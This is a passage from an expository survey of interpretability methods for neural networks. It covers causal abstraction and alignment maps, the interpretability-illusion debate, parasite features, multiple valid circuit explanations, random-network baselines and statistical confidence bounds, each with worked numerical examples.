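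The experiment with P, Q and R gives only limited support for linear maps. They picked out the right algorithm both times, but the researchers had trained those networks to keep each variable in its own units, which is the easiest case for a linear map. Linear maps can also produce false matches by activating pathways that the network doesn't normally use. On the Pythia models, they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests to Sutter and colleagues that even a linear map may learn part of the task.

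Another option is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Interpretability researchers had a similar dispute about probes, which are small models that predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may succeed by memorising examples or computing the property from scratch, even if the network never uses that property. Some researchers proposed measuring how well the same probe could memorise arbitrary labels. Others plotted accuracy against complexity, or measured how much information it takes to describe the probe and its remaining errors.

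A penalty for map complexity would have helped with the Pythia model. Early in training only large maps fitted it perfectly, but later a map with one or two layers was enough. Researchers can therefore learn something about the network from how complex a map an algorithm needs, even when a perfect map exists throughout. But there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity. If a linear map scores 90 per cent and a four-layer map scores 100 per cent, a researcher has to decide whether the extra ten points justify the more complex map. Sutter and colleagues say that researchers never settled this question in the dispute over probes. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the variables are linear.

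### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they deny that every such match explains what the network does. Their example is a pair of circuits for the equality task, where each of the four inputs is 0 or 1. Every other variable records the answer to a yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

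| Circuit M | Circuit M* |
|---|---|
| V₁: are x₁ and x₂ equal? | D₁: are x₁ and x₂ equal? |
| V₂: are x₃ and x₄ equal? | D₂: are the pairs both equal or both unequal? (computed directly from all four inputs) |
| Output: do V₁ and V₂ have the same value? | Output: a copy of D₂ |

A translation re-describes one set of variables as another without losing information. To turn M* into M, we let V₁ be D₁, and let V₂ be 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. This loses no information, because V₁ and V₂ together determine D₁ and D₂. On the input (0, 0, 0, 1), for example, M has V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 0, and outputs 0. M* has D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, which translate into the same values of V₁ and V₂.

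The difference appears when we intervene. If we set V₁ to 0 in M, both pairs count as unequal and the output changes to 1. Setting D₁ to 0 in M* has no effect on the output, because nothing in M* depends on D₁. We can make M* respond just as M does, but only with a more complicated operation that also gives D₂ a new rule, making it 1 exactly when x₃ and x₄ differ. This rule compares the second pair separately, which M* never does by itself, so we have to supply that step when we intervene.

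If such translations are allowed, Geiger and colleagues nevertheless count M* as an implementation of M, because the translated operations give perfect control. For every "what if" question about M, some operation on M* produces the corresponding result, and one can change V₁ without disturbing V₂. They suggest reading the theorem of Sutter and colleagues the same way, as a recipe for controlling a network using any algorithm that solves its task.

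This sort of control takes a lot of work, though. To write the lookup table for the two-unit network, we had to work out the algorithm's answer for each mixed pair and already know which activations make the network output "true". The algorithm didn't help us predict anything about the network. Geiger and colleagues add that the necessary maps were strikingly hard to find, which is true of the first-argument algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues found near-perfect maps for several other algorithms, including on untrained models.

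Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction alone is not enough to understand a network, and Geiger and colleagues agree that it is not enough for a good explanation. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call a far-fetched match an "implementation". Using the word this permissively has the advantage that a researcher who finds a match knows there is still work to do, but it makes "this network implements that algorithm" a much weaker claim than most readers would take it to be.

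Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation should also help predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, and we explain this by saying that the child uses circuit M. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect correct answers when arrows replace the faces, because the child only has to compare the arrows and can do the rest as before. We would have less reason to expect this of a child who used M*, which goes from all four objects to the answer in one step, because that child might have to learn the step again for arrows.

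## Spurious matches: passing the test through unused pathways

A rotation can't act as a lookup table, but it can still make a network seem to use a variable that has no effect on its output. Suppose a network has two units, u and v. Unit u is 1 for sentences about a woman and −1 for sentences about a man, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Unit v is 0 for every sentence, and the output equals v. The table shows what happens when we run the network on a sentence about a man and transplant activations from a sentence about a woman.

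| What we transplant | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| u alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v alone | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both units | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two sentences' activations differ by (2, 0). Along the diagonal, the difference is 1.41, so the transplant adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1). This changes v, even though v is the same for both sentences. If we swap base and source, the output becomes −1. Someone who tried only the diagonal would conclude that gender controls the output.

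### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. In their terms, u is disconnected and v is dormant. They looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. The variable was whether the right name comes first or second. They used DAS to learn one direction for it in a block of layer 8 units that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

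The table shows the percentage by which each transplant reduced the model's preference for the right name.

| What the test transplants | Block of units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8 | 124 |
| The learned direction | 47 | 141 |
| The learned direction without its ignored part | 14 | 128 |

The weights after the block turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions don't affect the output. Removing the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions eliminates most of its effect. (For the residual stream, the corresponding part is whatever the main name mover heads don't read.) Transplanting the whole block even strengthens the model's preference for the right name slightly. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so finding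 such a direction is little evidence of what the block has learned.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same pattern with facts. By changing a larger GPT-2 model's activations along a single direction, they could make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". This stopped working once they removed the part of the direction that the rest of the model ignores. They think this explains why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

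In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that faithful directions can also overlap with directions that later weights ignore. The inputs determine how activations vary, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid those directions.

Wu and colleagues illustrated this with a toy network from the original paper. The network turns a number x into the activations (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, so transplanting it from a run on 5 into a run on 1 makes the output 5. A transplant along the diagonal of the first two units also makes the output 5, and this is the illusion. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of the third unit's direction that the output ignores, the output was only 1.8. By this test, the third unit would count as an illusion too.

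Their figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than it was. If we stretch it back to length 1, as the formula for a transplant requires, the output is 5 again, but the diagonal also gives 5 after the same treatment. The objection therefore stands, because the test still can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

Wu and colleagues also noted that the direction in GPT-2's block changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so a component that removes half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger, because each direction there was trained on a single pair of facts and may carry over only one answer.

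Wu and colleagues are right that using ignored dimensions doesn't make a direction unfaithful. But Makelov and colleagues have evidence from the transplant of the whole block and the result with random weights that doesn't depend on that assumption.

Makelov and colleagues admit that the block might instead contain two directions that both carry the name's position and cancel each other out. In the two-unit network, a transplant along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), changes the output by −1, so we could say that gender raises the output along one diagonal and lowers it along the other. Transplants into these two units can't show which description is right. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is less likely in GPT-2, because random weights also produce such directions and strong effects would rarely cancel almost exactly.

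### Activations that no input produces

The diagonal transplant sets v to 1, a value that no sentence produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports similarly unnatural activations from interventions using distributed alignment search (DAS), sparse autoencoders, and a method that adds the average difference in activations between two classes.

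Unnatural activations are harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore what is unusual about them, but they can also activate a unit that is normally inactive. In one of the paper's examples, a network answers "A" if any of three units is active, and the third unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). The activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is 0 in all four cases. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A". The intervention seems to have worked, but the only active unit is the third, which no real member of class A activates.

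One remedy is to penalise DAS during training when a transplant produces activations far from the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the activations more natural without lowering IIA. According to the paper, this reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't remove it.

### Parasite features

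A transplant can also produce a false match through a direction that the network normally uses for something else. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes two directions that make this possible. A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two classes, such as sentences about men and sentences about women. A steering direction controls an output, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses differences along the discriminative direction to push activations along the steering direction, even though the two work independently in the network.

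Sutter and colleagues don't fully define "independently", but they count directions as independent if they concern unrelated concepts, such as gender and verb number in English. They treat the illusion in GPT-2 as a special case in which the network doesn't use the discriminative direction at all.

They prove that a linear map can create such a match under fairly mild conditions. Unlike a rotation, a general linear map can read a difference along one direction, multiply it by some factor and write the result along another. The directions must not be parallel, and the activations must satisfy

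gap / spread > (m + s) / 2d

Along the discriminative direction, the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero, each more than d away, and the spread is the largest difference between two activations in the same class. Along the steering direction, the output takes one value when the activation is above s and the other when it is below −s. The largest distance of any natural activation from zero is m, and the gap is the smallest distance between a natural activation and either threshold.

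Suppose d is 0.9 and the spread is 0.2. The verb is plural above 1 and singular below −1, and every sentence lies at −2, so s is 1, m is 2 and the gap is 1. The condition holds because 1/0.2 = 5 is greater than 3/1.8 ≈ 1.67, and any factor between these two numbers works. With a factor of 2, a transplant from a woman's sentence into a man's moves the activation by more than 3.6, from −2 to above 1.6, which makes the verb plural. A transplant between two men's sentences moves it by at most 0.4, so the verb stays singular.

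A transplant between two sentences about women also leaves the verb singular, but an algorithm that gives women plural verbs would make it plural. The proof depends on the unstated assumption that the network's ordinary outputs already match the algorithm's, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this example. Under the map, though, changing the gender can still change the verb.

For rotations, the conditions are stricter: d must exceed m + s, and the spreads within a class along the two directions must add up to less than twice the gap. A rotation can't amplify a difference, so in our example a transplant along the diagonal moves the activation only from −2 to about −1. If the differences in gender were five times as large, it would move to above 2.5 and the verb would become plural. (The paper's proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which pushes the output the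 wrong way. Adding them works.)

### Gender, verbs and the carry digit

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in language models. Their maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each rotated the activations and then applied a linear map to two of the resulting dimensions. The test transplanted one of those two dimensions.

Researchers trained a map to make Pythia-1B continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". On new sentences, changing the gender with this map strongly affected the verb. Plain rotations had a weaker effect in Pythia-1B but did about as well in GPT-2 Medium, where either kind of map multiplied the odds of the intended verb by roughly 12 at the best layer.

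A carry digit is a plausible part of an algorithm for addition, unlike the subject's gender in English verb agreement, and the MIB benchmark includes it. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but rotations had failed to find a carry digit in it. In 27 + 64 = 91 the units carry a ten, and in 18 + 11 = 29 they don't, so transplanting the carry digit from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 81. The more flexible maps reliably produced such changes in layer 20.

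The researchers next trained maps to change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, using the same difference between sums. No sensible method of addition has a carry digit worth 3, yet the transplants succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every amount. This strongly suggests that the training had created the connection, and that the original result was not evidence of a carry digit.

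Removing the two dimensions from the model's activations should have made many sums go wrong if the model relied on them to carry, but accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. In ten trials that removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy was 99.12 ± 0.13 per cent. The learned dimensions therefore seem to matter slightly more than random ones, but much less than they should if they held the carry digit.

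Networks can compensate for removed parts, as GPT-2 does with its backup heads, so this test doesn't prove that Llama never uses these dimensions. It also doesn't show that Llama has no carry digit, because Llama might store one elsewhere or in a non-linear form. A removal test would be meaningless for the gender example because the model doesn't normally choose verbs that way.

### Comparing a part with the whole

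Sutter and colleagues also mapped how the output depends on the two dimensions by moving prompts to points across the plane. For both parasite features, the two classes of prompts separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. The natural prompts of both classes lay in a region where the output didn't change.

For comparison, a map was trained on the grammatical number of the subject, which the model does use to choose between "is" and "are". With this map, prompts with singular subjects lay where the verb came out singular, and those with plural subjects lay where it came out plural.

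The position of the natural prompts is better evidence than the right angle between the diagonals, because a linear map can change angles but can't move a prompt into a different output region. It also suggests the simple test of transplanting both dimensions instead of one. If the two dimensions stored the carry digit, the transplant would change the answer by 10. With the parasite feature, it should change nothing, just as transplanting both u and v changes nothing in the two-unit network.

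Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend comparing the effect of every learned part with that of transplanting the whole state at the same location. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole when changes are small enough to treat as linear. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, a direction learned by DAS just before the output moved the answer three times as far as transplanting the whole state did. Most of this kind of excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole instead of rewarding it for a larger one.

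A larger effect than the whole state's doesn't prove that a direction is spurious, since part of the effect may be genuine. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream also had a larger effect (141 per cent) than the whole state (124 per cent), but it passed their other tests. A strong effect is more suspicious where the whole state has none, as in GPT-2's block of units. For the carry digit, transplanting the whole state would transplant the other digits too, so the two-dimensional plane is a better comparison.

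## Choosing among several models that pass

Ruling out spurious matches may still leave several explanations of the same network that pass every test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can single out one set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the usual criteria for explaining a neural network's behaviour similarly single out one explanation. They chose networks small enough to list and check every candidate, and nearly always found many that met the criteria.

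### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it on exclusive or (XOR), whose answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and then searched for explanations in two ways. They started one search from the network, running every possible circuit by itself, keeping those that always gave the right answer, and trying to read each unit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They started the other from two formulas for XOR and looked for units that matched the formulas' intermediate steps under interchange interventions.

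| What might have been unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits compute XOR perfectly by themselves |
| The reading of a circuit | Each circuit has 535.8 readings on average |
| The algorithm | Both formulas reach an IIA of 100 per cent |
| The algorithm's location | The two formulas have 159 perfect matches between them |

A circuit can have several readings because we have to choose which activations count as 0 and which as 1. In the two-unit network from earlier sections, a is the number of inputs that are 1, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. If we draw the line between 0 and 1, a is an OR gate, and if we draw it between 1 and 2, a is an AND gate. The rest of the circuit rules out some choices. Since b is an AND gate, reading a as AND too would make both units 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), so we couldn't tell these inputs apart, though the network gives them different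 outputs.

It is easy to build a network in which two different algorithms both reach an IIA of 100 per cent. Let the first layer compute

n = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)
m = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
f = x₁

and the second layer

d₁ = max(0, f − n − m)
d₂ = max(0, 1 − f − n − m)

The network outputs 1 if d₁ + d₂ is positive. One algorithm checks whether both inputs are 0 and whether both are 1, and outputs 1 if neither is true. We match its two variables to n and m. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true. We match its variables to d₁ and d₂. Transplanting n from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 0) changes the network's output to 0, as the first algorithm predicts. Transplanting d₁ from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0) changes the output to 1, as the second predicts. For each of the four variables, the network and the matching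 algorithm give the same output after a transplant for all 16 combinations of source and recipient inputs.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, but only up to four gates.

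These totals overstate the problem, because many of the explanations hardly differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, and the first two draw every line in the same place. They differ only in what the output would be if both units in the second layer counted as 0, which never happens for any input. For the same network, they report that four of 56 formulas for XOR have perfect matches. These four are two algorithms, each in two versions that differ only in which variables are negated. The longer algorithm checks twice whether any input is 1, so changing the result of one of these checks on (0, 0) should leave the answer at 0. The shorter one has a single check, matched to the same unit, so the same change should make the answer 1. By the paper's definition of IIA, the two algorithms can't both score 100 per cent, so the exact counts need some caution.

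The same team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They searched only its final part, which has three inputs and two hidden layers of three units, and found 3,209 circuits that worked. Each of these can complete any working circuit in the first part, so the team thinks the problem persists in larger networks. But the part they searched is about as small as the XOR network, so the result is weak evidence about networks whose layers are all large.

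### When two explanations conflict

Many philosophers of science accept explanatory pluralism, the view that the world is too complex for a single complete explanation. A street map and the Tube map both describe London, and neither is wrong, because they are used for different purposes. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude this kind of difference by holding the purpose and the type of simplification fixed. They call two explanations incompatible if the explanations still involve different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places.

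By that definition, the two algorithms in the example above are incompatible, but we don't need to choose between them. The network first computes n and m, then uses them to compute d₁ and d₂, so each algorithm correctly describes one stage. They conflict only if someone presents one of them as a complete description of the network. Two explanations conflict more seriously when they predict different results for the same intervention or new input. The sorting and counting algorithms for checking lists of the numbers 1 to 10 conflict in this way, because they can give different answers when a list contains an 11.

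On a pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to help people predict and control the system, so it doesn't matter if several succeed. Méloux and colleagues read the dispute over the interpretability illusion this way. Wu, Geiger and their co-authors defended the learned directions partly by arguing that these still let people predict and manipulate the network. This defence is fair if the user needs only the predictions and manipulations that someone has tested. But a user who relies on an explanation in untested cases has a practical reason to care which explanation is right.

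People who want a unique explanation can add criteria. One is to prefer the circuit with the fewest parts, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that having one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In their experiments, simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one. They also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test. They accept that uniqueness may not be achievable. Physicists can describe mechanics with either Lagrange's or Hamilton's equations, which seem to refer to different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

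Researchers may also be able to avoid naming an algorithm. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and they estimate equivalence by comparing activations. If a small model and a large one are equivalent on some task, researchers can study the small one instead. They still have to interpret it, and several interpretations may fit.

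### A simple rule with an exception

A different choice arises when no simple algorithm fits exactly. Suppose a network compares two printed digits and gets 99 of the 100 possible pairs right but treats 7 followed by 1 as equal. We could say that it checks whether the digits are equal, with one error. Or we could say that it checks whether they are either equal or 7 followed by 1, with no errors.

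The network strictly implements only the second algorithm under the definition of implementation that Geiger and colleagues use, but they see two reasons to prefer the first. It is simpler, and simple algorithms may predict more, since both people and neural networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions. The network may also belong to a larger system that treats the answer as a mistake and corrects it. If so, the simple algorithm describes what the network is moving towards.

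Which description is better depends on whether the exception persists when we change the typeface. If the network still fails on 7 followed by 1, anyone who uses it needs to know about that pair. If the error disappears or moves to another pair, "it checks whether they are equal, with about 1 per cent errors" is the better description.

The choice also determines whether we can say that something inside the network was wrong. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property of the input:

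1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to BERT treating the noun "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech. The second criterion excludes features like the gender unit in the previous section's two-unit network, whose information the network doesn't use.

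The digit network meets the third criterion under the simple description, because its internal variable can record "equal" when the digits differ. Under the exact description, the variable correctly records "equal, or 7 followed by 1", so there is no mistake. If we add an exception to the description for every error, no network misrepresents anything. Geiger and colleagues conclude that talk of misrepresentation seems to depend on sometimes preferring a less accurate abstraction.

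*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It also argues that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about it less general. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, so there is room to drop one. But anyone trying to find out why a model fails will need some way to say that its internal state was wrong.

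### Predicting answers to new inputs

If two explanations fit the original tests equally well, researchers can test which one still works on new inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether variables found on ordinary prompts can predict when a model will answer altered prompts correctly. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks, each with two kinds of alteration that didn't change the right way to solve it. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two others, and one of its alterations replaces dollars with another currency.

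They used DAS to find where the model stores an intermediate variable. For each new prompt, they then copied the variable's activations into several ordinary prompts that the model had answered correctly, and checked how often the output matched the algorithm's prediction. If it often did, they predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly.

They compared this with two common methods. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and the other trains a probe on the last token's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows four of the ten altered settings, with the best version of the probability method in each.

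| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy, before and after (per cent) | Answer probability | Probe | Transplants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency | 96, 91 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Two people (the Mary and John task), names from another language | 98, 83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual questions, different examples in the prompt | 90, 78 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 65, 55 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

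Transplants did best in eight of the ten settings and raised the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. The probe scored higher than transplants on ordinary price questions, 0.96 to 0.91, but its score fell sharply when the currency changed. It had evidently learned something that correlates with right answers on ordinary prompts but isn't part of how the model reaches them.

The advantage was small for multiple-choice questions, where the known algorithm covers little more than the format. Huang and colleagues also found that variables with a higher IIA were generally better predictors, but this relation disappeared as IIA approached 100 per cent. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the better predictor when two locations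 have a similar IIA.

This is a more useful tie-breaker than counting parts because it favours the explanation that will help most with unfamiliar inputs, but it needs a task that has them. XOR has only four possible inputs, so new cases can't help us choose between explanations of an XOR network unless we first decide what the network should do with other numbers. The experiment also supports the tie-breaker only indirectly, because it compared ways of predicting errors, not rival algorithms for one task.

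### Comparing a network with an untrained one

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. They had tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and they had left out the standard correction for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. One demonstration used 300 sentences from film reviews and a version of BERT with random weights. Some patterns in the network's activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe could distinguish favourable from unfavourable reviews better than chance.

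Correcting for the number of tests removes chance correlations. Some effects are harder to deal with because they are far above chance but no larger than those the same method finds in a random network. For example, a probe can detect "wonderful" and "dreadful" from a random network's activations, even though the network has learned nothing about reviews. Méloux and colleagues likewise found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

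The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and compare the results. If the trained network scores higher than each of 20 randomised ones, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Researchers can also randomise one part of the network at a time, or use a partly trained version, to find out what training contributed. This is an easy way to expose many false findings, but it doesn't help researchers choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network and fail on the random ones.

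For that, the paper asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. If the questions are interchange interventions, and D is 0 when the answers agree and 1 when they don't, IIA is 1 − L(e). An explanation is identifiable if only one of those allowed has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

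This is a sensible way to combine pluralism with strict standards. People may choose different questions, but the network then determines which explanations answer them best. Asking fewer questions doesn't help us choose between explanations, because any that answered every question correctly will still pass, and others may pass too. New interventions can separate two explanations if they predict different results. Preferring the simpler one sometimes doesn't work, for example when the two are equally simple mirror images of each other.

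### What a confidence bound certifies

Even the score of a single explanation is uncertain, because it comes from a sample of tests. Asiaee gives bounds that stay valid however often researchers check the score during testing. With the simplest formulas, 1,000 tests give a 95 per cent margin of error of 4.3 percentage points if the researcher fixed that number in advance, but 9.5 points if they were free to stop at any time.

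A second method is often much tighter. For each possible value m of the true average score, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against m. After n tests, the gambler has

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

where Yₜ is the score on test t, between 0 and 1, and λₜ is a stake chosen before that test. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. We can therefore reject every m whose gambler gets that far, whenever it happens. When the scores vary little, the gamblers betting against wrong values get rich quickly.

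Asiaee tried both methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits and a simplified version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each unit's value had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced with its value from another image, the two networks agreed about 99 per cent of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify that agreement was at least 90 per cent, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method. When the chance of replacement was 50 per cent, agreement fell to 69 per cent, and neither method could certify the 90 per cent claim.

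A certificate covers only the average, so two networks that agree in 99 per cent of cases may still disagree every time on some rare kind of input. A researcher who tests many explanations and reports the best one also needs a stricter standard. For 85 circuits, a simple correction is to divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by 85.

Even a bound that accounts for all this doesn't show that an explanation is the only one or the right one. Asiaee says that the method reliably estimates a score but can't show whether the explanation captures the causal structure of interest. In GPT-2 small, for example, the method tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads on the sentences about Mary and John. It measured how much of the original preference for the right name returned when a circuit's activations were restored in an altered sentence. Certifying that at least 90 per cent returned took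 110 tests for the smallest circuit and 102 for the largest. Both circuits pass, so a researcher has to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether the ten extra heads help to predict the model's mistakes on new sentences.
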